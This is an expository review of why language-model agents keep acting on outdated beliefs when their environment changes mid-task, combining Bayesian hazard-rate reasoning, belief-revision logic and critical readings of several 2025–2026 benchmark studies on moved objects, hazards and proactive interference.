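# Why Language Models Fail to Revise Their Beliefs When the Environment Changes Mid-Task

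## Beliefs about a world that can change

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers increasingly use language models as agents. The model writes an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Over a long task, the model forms a picture of its surroundings, such as which folder holds a file or which corridor has a guard in it. The surroundings can change during the task, and models often go on acting on the old picture. Some 2026 models find nearly every moved object when text describes the world, but models do far worse when they must see the world in images or discover a hidden rule change. Researchers have offered several competing explanations, and judging between them requires a theory of what an ideal agent would believe in the same position.

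Suppose a treasure lies in one of ten places. An agent sees where it is, does something else, and comes back twenty steps later. The treasure may have moved while the agent was away, and nobody has told the agent whether it has. The agent should probably go back to where it saw the treasure. If it finds nothing there, should it look again more carefully or try somewhere else?

The agent cannot see all ten places at once, a condition researchers call partial observability. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) handles this by giving the agent a belief state, which is its current estimate of the parts of the world it cannot see, ideally with a probability for each possibility. A single best guess would be simpler but would discard too much information. In the paper's example, a robot is almost certain that it is in the northeast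 corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it stored only the likelier floor, it would have no reason to stop and read a sign. An agent with a full set of properly computed probabilities also does not need to remember anything else, since no further detail about its past would improve its estimate of the present.

A silent change is an unannounced change in the environment that shows up only in later observations or outcomes. The hazard rate is the probability that the hidden state changes at a given step.

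### The treasure example in numbers

Let there be n places, and let the treasure relocate at each step with probability h. A relocation drops it in one of the n places at random. (One relocation in n therefore puts it back where it was, so h slightly overstates the hazard rate in the strict sense.) If the agent gives a place probability p now, then one step later it should give that place (1 − h)p + h/n. Either nothing moved and the old figure stands, or the treasure moved and every place has an equal claim. Each step shrinks the distance between p and 1/n by a factor of 1 − h. Starting from a certain sighting, the chance that the treasure is still in the same place after k steps is

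1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − h)^k

With ten places, h = 0.05 and twenty steps, this comes to about 0.42. The other nine places share the remaining 0.58, or about 0.06 each, so the agent should try the old place first.

Now the agent looks in the old place and finds nothing. Suppose that a look misses the treasure 10% of the time when it is there. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each place by the chance that this look would find nothing if the treasure were in that place, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Before rescaling, the old place gets 0.42 × 0.1, and the others are unchanged. After rescaling, the old place is the least likely, at about 0.07, compared with about 0.10 for each of the others.

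The same failed look means something quite different when the sighting is fresh:

| Steps since the sighting | Chance the treasure is still there | The same chance after one failed look | Each other place after that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With these settings, the agent should look in the same place a second time at fourteen steps or fewer, and go elsewhere at fifteen or more. When an agent in an experiment returns to an empty place, it may be making an error or doing the right thing, and an observer cannot tell which without knowing how often things move and how reliable a look is.

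If an agent sets h = 0 and is certain of its sighting, no number of empty looks can move it to a new belief. It gives the old place probability 1 and every other place 0. An empty look multiplies the 1 by 0.1 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so rescaling returns the old place to 1. If looks never miss, an empty look leaves every place at 0, and the probabilities cannot be rescaled.

Salge and Polani (2014) simulated an agent that has that second problem in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*. Their world also has ten places and one treasure. Each turn, the agent visits the place it thinks likeliest and learns, without error, whether the treasure is there. Its score is the share of turns on which it finds the treasure, which is 0.180 when the treasure never moves. They then gave the treasure a 0.01 probability of moving each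 turn. An agent that still assumes a fixed treasure rules out each empty place permanently, so if the treasure moves to a place already ruled out, the agent eventually rules out all ten and searches at random. Its score drops to 0.148. When they gave the agent the one-step rule above, with h set to the true 0.01, its score returned to 0.180.

The repaired agent benefits from remembering the order of its search. The treasure has had the most time to move to the place the agent checked first, so that place now has the highest probability and the agent returns there first. Resetting the agent's beliefs after ten empty looks would also have avoided the random search, but it would have lost that order. The treasure moves only once in a hundred turns on average, but ignoring that hazard rate still lowered the agent's score by almost a fifth.

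*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives how much an ideal observer should trust a long run of agreeing evidence in a simplified case. One of two sources produces noisy signals, and the active source can switch at each step with probability h, the hazard rate. When h is 0, the observer adds up all the evidence, so it takes a hundred equally strong signals for one source to cancel a hundred for the other. When h is 0.5, only the latest signal counts. Between these values, the observer should enter each step with odds of at most (1 − h)/h in favour of its current belief, or 19 to 1 for h = 0.05. Because of this limit, a few strong contrary signals are always enough to reverse its belief, however long the earlier run was.

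Setting the hazard rate too high also causes errors, because the observer discards good evidence and reacts to noise. Outside the laboratory, an agent isn't told the right rate. It has to estimate how often its world changes, and an estimate that is too low can make it stubborn even when every later calculation is correct.

### Revising a belief and updating it

The treasure agent changed its beliefs in two ways. Over the twenty steps, it became less confident because the world might have changed. Then it looked and found nothing, which gave it new information about the world at that moment. Logicians distinguish between these two kinds of change. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), by the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon, reserves "update" for bringing beliefs up to date when the world has changed, and "revision" for taking in new information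 about a world that has stayed the same.

The two can lead to different conclusions from seemingly the same fact. Suppose an agent knows that a treasure is in chest A or chest B. If it learns that chest B is empty and always has been, it should conclude that the treasure is in chest A. If it learns instead that somebody has just emptied chest B, it has learned nothing about chest A, and the treasure may be in chest A or may be gone. In the first case, the agent drops the possibilities that conflict with the new information. In the second, it works out how each possibility would have changed to make the new information true, and keeps all the results.

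Before Katsuno and Mendelzon, the leading theory, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, dealt only with revision. Freund and Lehmann (1994) spell out its assumptions in *Belief revision and rational inference*: the agent's knowledge changes while the world does not, new information overrides old beliefs, and the agent keeps as many of its other beliefs as it can. Keeping them is sensible if the world does not change, but riskier when one surprise may be the first sign of several changes.

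In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern call the contrast between fixed and changing worlds a little misleading. They argue that revision can work in a changing world as long as the sentences describing that world do not change their truth. "At time 0 the block was on the table" stays true even if the block later falls to the floor, whereas "the block is on the table" becomes false. In their framework, revision and update both condition on new evidence and differ mostly in what the agent assumed beforehand. Revision starts from complete confidence that the sentences do not change their truth, which is equivalent to the treasure agent's h = 0. They also criticize Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update because it always explains a surprise by a recent change, though a treasure found missing after twenty steps could have disappeared at any of them.

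An agent at work needs both update and revision, often within the same step. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, assigns update to carrying out a plan or replanning after a failure, and revision to sensing or receiving a message. But the agent often cannot tell which operation is right for its evidence. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner that believes a bird, Tweety, has a broken wing. If the reasoner then gets evidence that Tweety can fly, the wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken. The observation alone does not show which, and the paper does not strictly separate the two operations.

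The same holds for most experiments on language models. From here on, "belief revision" therefore means replacing a belief that new evidence has made untenable, including when the world has changed.

### Where a language model keeps its beliefs

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and in ordinary use those weights stay fixed during a task. Anything the model learns during the task must come through its context, the text or images it can read while answering, including the record of its own earlier steps. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and this becomes part of the context as they write it.

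*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when a system with fixed weights has to adapt in this way. A longer context holds more evidence about the same situation if the world is stable, but part of that evidence goes stale if the world changes. Run and Ding call an item in the context valid if the agent's decisions are at least as good with it as without it, given how the world is now. An item's age alone does not determine whether it is valid. A recent success can mislead the agent if the rule has just changed, and a very old observation can become useful again if the treasure returns to its first hiding place.

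Friedman and Halpern's point about sentences applies here. Suppose a model reads "the treasure is in the red chest" at step 3. In the simplest kind of agent, that sentence is still in the context word for word at step 40, even if the treasure has since moved, and nothing marks it as out of date. The model has to use the sentence's position in the sequence to interpret it as "at step 3 the treasure was in the red chest", and then judge how reliable an observation that old is.

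Revising a belief is much harder when the change is silent. If the model later reads in its context that the treasure is now in the blue chest, it only needs to prefer the later line to the earlier one. After a silent change, it must infer what happened, perhaps from only an empty chest or an action that no longer works.

### Five steps at which revision can break

Between a change in the world and a change in what the agent does about it lie five steps:

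1. The agent meets the evidence. It looks in the right place, or takes an action whose result depends on what has changed.
2. It notices the conflict between this evidence and what it believed.
3. It diagnoses the cause. The treasure may have moved, the look may have missed it, or the original sighting may have been wrong.
4. It replaces the old belief with one that fits.
5. It acts on the new belief.

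An agent does not always see the evidence of a change, because looking for it takes a step that the agent could have spent on the task. In the framework of Kaelbling and colleagues, every action both affects the world and yields information, and the agent weighs the two together. An agent that takes the hazard rate to be zero sees no value in rechecking what it already knows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down on long tasks, describes a simulated robot whose gripper fails at random. The robot drops a block, does not look at the scene again, and keeps failing although its reasoning about the overall task is correct. A web agent in the same study makes the opposite mistake and believes in a change that did not happen. After a slow page load and a pop-up banner, it assumes that it has reached one user's profile, while the interface is still on another's.

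Knowing why something changed can help an agent predict what else will change. An agent can search the other nine places for the missing treasure without knowing who took it, but in other tasks the cause affects what it should do next. Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* describes an agent that first explains a surprising observation by the most plausible event that could have caused it, and then predicts that event's other effects. Suppose a warehouse agent is expecting a truck that has not arrived. If the most likely reason is a breakdown, only that truck will be late. If it is snow on the road, two other trucks that use the same road will also be late, and the agent should change its staffing now. An agent that only noted the missing truck would not expect these further delays. If one of the other two trucks arrives on time, snow is no longer a plausible explanation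 and the agent has to look for another.

A scheme close to these five steps is already used to score real runs. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, in environments altered so that a familiar method no longer works. It labels the steps of a run as observed, recognized, diagnosed, revised or solved. A step counts as observed only if evidence of the alteration appears in the output, and as recognized only if the agent treats that evidence as unexpected or suspicious. To count as revised, the agent must succeed in removing or getting around the obstacle.

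That strictness makes the labels easier to apply, but it does not distinguish revising a belief from acting on the revised belief. An agent that knows the treasure is gone but walks back to the old place anyway would look much like one that never changed its mind. Telling them apart requires asking the model what it believes as well as watching what it does. The distinction matters because models differ in which step fails, and a remedy for one step may not help with another. For example, better reasoning about evidence does little for a model that never looks again and so lacks the new evidence.

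## Tests with moved objects and moving threats

The most direct test for a stale belief about location is to move some of the objects in a place the model has already explored, then send the model back in. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, ran this test in simulated homes. They made two versions of each home, one where the model reads descriptions of what is in front of it and one where it gets pictures. The layouts are the same, so a gap between the scores comes mostly from the difference between text and pictures.

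### Twelve objects, four changes

Each home has three connected rooms, each six squares by six with four objects. The model starts at a random spot with only the number of rooms and the names of the twelve objects, and has to find out the rest by exploring. It can go to an object in view, turn in place, or look at a 90-degree slice of the room. In the text version, a look returns lines such as "chair is front-left and near" and the direction the object faces. In the picture version, it returns an image, and the model also has reference pictures that show distances and the front of each object.

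As the model explores, the researchers ask it to write a map showing the position and facing of every object it has seen. The map serves as an imperfect belief probe, a question or measurement used to read out what a model takes to be true at a given step. Models given the correct map answered about 95% of spatial questions correctly, but having to write their own map first slightly lowered their scores. Some errors on the maps may therefore come from writing the map rather than from what the model believes.

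After the model explores, the researchers move or turn four of the twelve objects. The model then explores again, with the full record of its first exploration still in context, and reports which objects have changed. Because its task is to find changes, it has a reason to look again, which an agent busy with other work would lack. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025.

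| Version | Model | Turned objects identified | Moved objects identified | Steps in the second exploration | Steps after the last changed object came into view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 97.9% | 98.4% | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7% | 98.8% | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 68.0% | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Pictures | Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 82.5% | 10.3 | 3.2 |

The identification figures are F1 scores, which fall both when a model misses a change and when it reports one that did not happen. The two models make almost no mistakes with text, but with pictures they do fairly well on moved objects and very badly on turned ones. Too little exploration does not explain the errors. GPT-5.2 spent almost half of its second exploration walking around after every changed object had come into view, and it still did not notice the conflict.

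Three people explored some of the same homes and answered spatial questions about them. They averaged 96% with pictures, compared with 57% for Gemini 3 Pro. But nothing moved in the homes they explored, so the study has no human score for belief revision.

### Two measures of inertia

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models show belief inertia, meaning that a stated or measured belief tends to stay near its old value after the model has observed contrary evidence. They measure it separately for facing and for position. Another probing study also uses the term.

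Every object faces north, south, east or west. The facing measure scores a turned object 1 if the model's map gives it the same facing after the second exploration as before, and 0 otherwise.

The position measure has to handle beliefs that move part of the way. Take a chair that has moved, and draw two arrows from its true new position. One points to where the model used to place the chair, and the other to where the model places it now. If θ is the angle between the arrows and d is the distance between the old belief and the new one, then

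position inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is 1 when the remaining error points directly toward the old location, and −1 when it points the opposite way. The second factor shrinks as the new belief gets further from the old one, at a rate that depends on σ, the model's ordinary placement error. The researchers estimate σ from unchanged objects that the model sees again.

Suppose the model placed the chair at square 2 of a corridor, the chair is now at square 6, and σ is one square.

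| Where the model now places the chair | Position inertia |
|---|---|
| Square 2 (no change) | 1.00 |
| Square 3 | 0.61 |
| Square 5 | 0.01 |
| Square 6 (correct) | 0 |
| Square 7 | 0.00 |

A model that moves the chair only one square gets a high inertia score, while one that places it within a square of its true position scores almost nothing, in whichever direction it errs. The next table gives the average inertia, as a percentage, and the accuracy of the maps. The "before" figures cover all the objects in a home before anything changes, and the "after" figures cover only the objects that changed.

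| Version | Model | Facing correct, before | Facing correct, after | Facing inertia | Position score, before | Position score, after | Position inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 5.5% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 12.5% |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 75.5% | 72.9% | 5.7% |
| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 16.7% | 68.9% | 42.0% | 42.9% | 34.7% |
| Pictures | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 30.3% | 51.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% | 14.4% |

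### Poor eyesight can look like inertia

The researchers read the high figures for pictures as a failure to overwrite old beliefs. The accuracy figures make that reading doubtful, because most of the inaccuracy was there before the environment changed. With pictures, GPT-5.2 got only a fifth of the facing directions right before any objects were turned, which is worse than guessing among four directions, and a sixth right afterwards. Its position score did not fall. The comparison is rough, because the first score covers all objects and the second covers only the few that changed, and because the model has had a second look by the end.

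The facing measure does not distinguish between a model that fails to update its belief and one that consistently misreads pictures. Suppose a sofa faces north and the model reads it as facing east. The researchers turn it to face south, and the model again reads east. The sofa scores 1 for inertia, even though the model may have judged its direction anew each time. Such misreadings must be common, because when an object first came into view, GPT-5.2 got its facing right 34% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 44%, compared with practically 100% for both in text. Random guessing would repeat the old answer only a quarter of the time, so it cannot explain inertia of 51% and 69%, but consistent misreading could.

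A less obvious weakness of the position measure is that it can give a positive average score to a model with no bias towards the old location. Zhang and colleagues expect such a model to average about zero, because its errors should point towards the old location as often as away from it. But the second factor gives more weight to errors that land near the old belief. In the chair example, suppose a model misses by two squares in either direction equally often, so that σ is 2. It scores 0.61 when it places the chair at square 4 and −0.01 when it places it at square 8, which averages to 0.30. With errors of one square, the average would be under 0.01.

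With pictures, a position score of 43% implies a typical error of up to about 85% of the objects' typical distance from the map's origin, compared with up to 36% for GPT-5.2's score in text. So some of the model's 34.7% position inertia could be noise, though the published averages don't show how much.

The text version gives cleaner evidence of inertia because the description states which way an object faces, so misread pictures cannot explain the errors. GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction for 5.5% of turned objects, and Gemini 3 Pro for 7.9%. These rates show that the effect exists in text but is small.

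In the picture version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also lost good beliefs when nothing had changed, which fits poorly with the idea that models generally hold on to old beliefs. At each step before any change, the researchers checked whether the model's belief about an object it had already seen had become worse. Beliefs about which way an object faced held up in only 65% of checks for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini 3 Pro.

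A better test would show the changed rooms to a copy of the model that had never seen the old ones. If the copy is just as bad at identifying which way objects face, the problem is perception. The old record is interfering with the first model's answers if the copy does much better. *EvoNav-Bench* (2026), a navigation test in rooms that change between stages, includes an agent of this kind, which clears its map and object list at the start of every stage.

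### The same history in words and in pictures

Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SpaMEM*, tried to separate seeing from remembering with a much larger set of scenes. They built 1,000 simulated houses in which objects appear, move between containers and surfaces, and disappear, often over more than 25 steps. They then tested eight open-weight vision-language models (models that take images as well as text, with weights anyone can download) from the InternVL, LLaVA and Qwen families. The models answered at three levels:

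- At the first level, the model sees one moment and lists the objects, so it needs no memory.
- At the second, it also gets a correct written history of the scene.
- At the third, it gets only the sequence of images and has to keep track by itself.

With the written history, the models' lists of objects had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. With only images of the same sequences of events, they scored between 0.07 and 0.19. Liao and colleagues take this drop to mean that the models lack a lasting visual memory and can only track changes described in text.

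Results at the first level suggest that much of the drop comes simply from poor image recognition. InternVL3, the best model at that level, scored only 0.36 on a single moment with nothing to remember. It scored 0.90 with the written history and 0.13 with images alone. More than half of that drop is already present at the first level, although the comparison is loose because the first level asks about a smaller group of objects. Qwen3-VL did slightly better on the image sequences than on single moments. The written history also helps with more than memory, because it states what was in each scene, which a model with poor recognition could not have worked out from the images.

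Memory does seem to fail in one of the harder tasks, where models had to name the series of containers an object had passed through. With images alone, every model scored 0.00. Even with a correct written history, the best score was only 0.20, which errors in perception cannot explain.

They also report that models detect single removals fairly well but fail to combine them into a correct overall picture. The evidence that models detect single removals well is weak. On image sequences, all eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.62 at spotting removals between steps, though their scores differ widely on other tasks. Scores this close suggest that the models share a default answer, such as that nothing was removed.

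Newer models have better visual perception in at least some respects. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes an example in which models compare two views of a table and judge how far a glass jug has moved. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol gave the correct answer, 2 cm to the right. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right and were within 2 cm. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected no movement, which would leave it with no reason to revise its belief about the jug's position. This is only one example, so it is weak evidence of how well these models detect movement in general.

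*Seeking in Space* (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku for the positions of objects at the end of an exploration. The median error was about 0.4 to 0.5 metres for objects whose images were still in the context. Once an object's images had dropped out, the models could no longer locate it, even though the context still held a written record of their own movements. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer questions about such objects rather than give a false location. The objects do not move in this test, so it measures perception and memory but not belief revision. The results make poor perception of position a less likely explanation for the newest models' failures to revise when the images are still in the context.

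In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) put a vision-language model on a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot and had it check remembered objects. In three matched situations where the memory was out of date, a baseline system headed for the remembered location each time, while their system headed for the edge of the area it had explored.

Dropping a memory after a failed look is not safe either. In some pairs of trials, one with the object in place and one with it removed, the robot recorded the same run of failed detections. Looking again from nearby often gave the same result as the first look. In the treasure calculation above, each look missed independently, so a second empty look counted as much as the first. If the second look repeats the first one's mistake, it adds almost no evidence, and the robot needs a different viewpoint. Even a different viewpoint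 did not always show whether the object was still there. The researchers therefore had the robot stop using a doubtful memory to choose its destination, without concluding that the object was gone.

### Safe ground that becomes dangerous

An agent may walk into a hole because its belief about the ground is outdated or because it planned badly. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) designed a test that can distinguish these causes fairly well.

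The test world is a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of which are holes. The agent has a written note for every square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". In the main condition, 12 to 16 squares in one or more clusters are due to switch between ice and hole before the agent starts, and about 14% of the notes end up wrong. The agent doesn't have to search for the changes, because its context contains the whole current lake at every step, along with the wrong notes.

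Sun and Zhang gave six models the lake as text and asked only which notes were out of date. Four did well, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 each averaging an F1 score above 0.88. The same models then had to cross the lake, again given as text. The table shows the share of 250 attempts that ended in a hole.

| Model | No notes | Notes, some out of date | Notes after the model has removed those it judges out of date |
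|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

In the first column, where nothing misled GPT-4o, it fell into a hole in 28% of attempts through bad planning alone. Out-of-date notes raised that rate by 46 percentage points. The falls with out-of-date notes also came early, after 8.5 steps on average, while successful crossings took 14.5. The agent was walking straight onto squares marked as safe in its notes.

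GPT-4o could find the wrong notes when asked to, but it did not check them on its own while choosing its steps. In the last column, the model reviewed its notes in batches of ten before setting out, and the death rate fell almost to the level without notes. Using the true answers to remove exactly the stale notes changed GPT-4o's success rate by no more than two percentage points compared with its own review, so the remaining deaths have little to do with undetected stale notes. The extra danger was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus, a newer model, so it is not a fixed effect of having old notes in the context.

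When Sun and Zhang showed the models the lake as a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus still identified the incorrect notes with an F1 score of 0.887, but GLM-5.1's score fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the "safe" notes whose squares had become holes and 5.0% of those that were still correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92.5% and 1.4% of these notes, respectively. Sun and Zhang argue that GLM-5.1 could read the picture but relied on its notes instead. If it had trouble reading the picture, they reason, the rate at which it flagged notes would have varied with the image.

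That argument does not hold for a model that could get nothing from the picture, since its rate would also be flat. The crossing results also suggest that GLM-5.1 could not read the picture. Without any notes, it crossed the lake in 83% to 93% of attempts when it had the text, depending on how the lake changed, but failed all 90 attempts when it had the picture. Giving it partly wrong notes raised its success with pictures to between 7% and 23%. If it could read the picture but preferred its notes, removing the notes should have raised its success rate.

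### Fire, spreading hazards and predators

In the frozen lake's main condition, the danger does not move once the crossing begins. If a threat keeps moving, the agent must also predict where it will be next. *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025) tests this with escapes from a burning room. A model sees how the fire and other moving things behave over six rounds, then writes its whole escape route. Each of the 500 rooms has a way out, but the fire changes the length of the shortest safe route.

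Six of the eight models, all from 2023 and 2024, failed almost every test even without a spreading fire, so the informative results come from the other two. GPT-4 found a working route in 74.8% of rooms when nothing moved and in 8.8% when the fire spread. GPT-4o-mini went from 80.8% to 12.0%. The researchers describe the loss as more than 50%, and for these two models it was 66 and 69 percentage points.

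The researchers also tested each stage separately, supplying the correct answers to the earlier stages each time. GPT-4 was good at noticing which moving things mattered, with an F1 score of 90%, but it worked out the rule for how the fire spreads in only 21% of cases. When given the rule, it scored 38% on predicting the fire three rounds ahead. When given the fire's correct future positions and asked only for a route, it succeeded in 13.4% of rooms, barely better than when it had to do every stage itself. Correct beliefs hardly helped, so most of the failure lay in planning around a moving obstacle. The test also doesn't involve belief revision in the usual sense, because the model gets no new observation after it commits to a route.

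*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a game where they alternate between observing and acting. The agent must collect three keys on a square grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the five-by-five area around it. Hazards can spread to neighbouring squares at every step. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game teleports the player to a fixed landing square. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model won.

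| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, sampling error on most of these figures is around 6 or 7 percentage points, so the changing order of the top four models may mean little. Sampling error doesn't explain the low scores, but their cause is hard to establish. Up to a fifth of the squares in view can be shown incorrectly, moves can fail, and some squares follow undisclosed rules. Nobody asked the models where they thought the hazards were, so an agent that steps on one may have lost track of it, misread the square, slipped, or accepted the penalty to save time.

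The game is also a limited test of silent change. The instructions warn the agent that the world may change, and a log reports some of the shifts. On the smallest grid, GPT-5.2's wins took 35 steps on average, so a typical win ended before the first teleport.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then tested each difficulty on its own. Models generally won fewer games as the spreading rate increased. Gemini 3 Flash did particularly badly at the higher rates, while Gemini 3 Pro held steady. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the teleport came every 10 steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore. They ran five games per setting, so one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

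*EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same ambiguity. Its agents cross a maze but can see only the part near them, and the two harder levels add two moving monsters. GPT-4.1 finished 73% of 90 mazes, and people finished 90%. These averages include 30 easy mazes with no monsters, and the study did not measure where players believed the monsters were.

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison with animals, examined what an agent does when it cannot currently see the threat. Eight mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them and punished them with puffs of air. The robot started each round out of sight. In a simulated copy of the arena, the researchers trained an agent on the same task by trial and error and tested a GPT-4 agent without any such training.

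The mice reached the water uncaught in 86% of rounds and the trained agent in about 80%, but they behaved differently. The mice paused near the entrance in about 28% of rounds, while the trained agent never did. The mice visited 77% of the arena, and the trained agent visited 21%, mostly along direct routes to the goal. Pausing gives a mouse a chance to see the robot before committing. An agent with a well-calibrated belief would also have reason to look first, since an unseen predator could be in many places.

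The GPT-4 agent behaved more like the trained one. Although it wrote that it was "Moving cautiously towards the goal", it headed into the arena without any apparent strategy and took evasive action only after the robot came into view. Han and colleagues ran few trials with it because of the cost and give no success rate. The agent mentioned the unseen predator in its written reasoning, so it had not simply forgotten the threat. But the trials did not separately measure where it expected the robot to be, so they cannot show whether its belief was wrong or whether it failed to act on a correct one.

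## First explanation: earlier values interfere with the latest one

Suppose an agent choosing a route at step 40 has two lines in its context: "the guard is in the north corridor" from step 3 and "the guard is in the east corridor" from step 30. Both lines fit the question of where the guard is, and only their order shows which one to use. If the guard has moved ten times, ten outdated lines fit the question as well as the current one does. The first explanation for stale beliefs is that the old lines interfere with the new one, so the model sometimes uses an old location even though it has read the new one and could report it.

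Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier information makes later information harder to recall. The reverse is called retroactive interference. An agent would show retroactive interference if it named the east corridor when asked where the guard first stood.

MacLeod's *Interference theory* traces the first experiments on proactive interference to John Bergström in 1893. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card, then moved the piles and had them sort the deck again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often made errors of perseveration, which means continuing with a choice after it has stopped being right. When the second deck had different words or pictures, people were hardly slower, so tiredness was not the cause.

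### Hundreds of overwritten values

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted this idea for language models. Its simplest example is a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model asked for the latest reading should answer 125.

In the main test, the model reads a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform". Each key receives between 3 and 400 values, all words from its category, and the updates to different keys are randomly interleaved. The model must then give the last value of every key. Every update is in the text and the last one always counts, so the model doesn't have to infer anything.

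Accuracy declined log-linearly, falling by roughly the same amount each time the number of values per key doubled. It fell most slowly in the largest models. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one had dropped to 0% by 400 values.

The errors also changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value that came just before the latest one. With more updates, models returned much older values. With the most updates, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream, although many wrong answers were still values from the first few updates.

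A longer stream is harder to search, so Wang and Sun also ran a version with a fixed length. The stream had 46 keys with 125 or 350 values each, and only the number of keys that the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two keys, but right less than 5% of the time when reporting all 46. Length therefore cannot explain the whole decline. But this version varies the number of keys to report while the number of old values per key stays the same.

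Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct control in *When Context Changes*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, pairs of equally long prompts. In one prompt, a variable received several values in turn, and in the other it received only one. The model was nearly perfect with one value and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable it was asked about.

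Small models can fail with far fewer than 400 values. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) used short prompts that updated one attribute of one person, such as a mood or an occupation. Phi-3.5-mini gave the latest value 62% of the time after 8 values, Mistral-7B 44% after 16, and Qwen2.5-7B 81% after 64.

Models seem to fail even when they understand the task. When Wang and Sun first asked where the answer would be, the models could correctly say it was at the end of the stream, but they did no better at retrieving it. Inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. The remaining errors clustered on values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented reply, then presenting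 the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

### The first value or the latest

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest value, so their results cannot show whether models have trouble with new information in particular or with long lists in general. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value or the latest. Each session again had 46 categories, with 3 to 300 values in each. Both questions used identical input, so differences in the material could not make one harder than the other.

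With 3 values per category, accuracy averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values, then fell to 73% with 100 and 46% with 200.

Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values N on a logarithmic scale:

score = ∫ accuracy(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

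A model that is always right scores about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest. The gap averaged 69.5 points but varied greatly between models.

| Model | Score on the first value | Score on the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 138.7 | 100.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |

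The direction of the gap, which is the same in all 39 models, is more trustworthy than its size in any one model, because some individual scores look questionable. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score on the first value, but with 300 values o1 was still 100% accurate and GPT-5 was down to 38%, so GPT-5 should have a smaller area under the curve. Five models also share a score of exactly 162.5.

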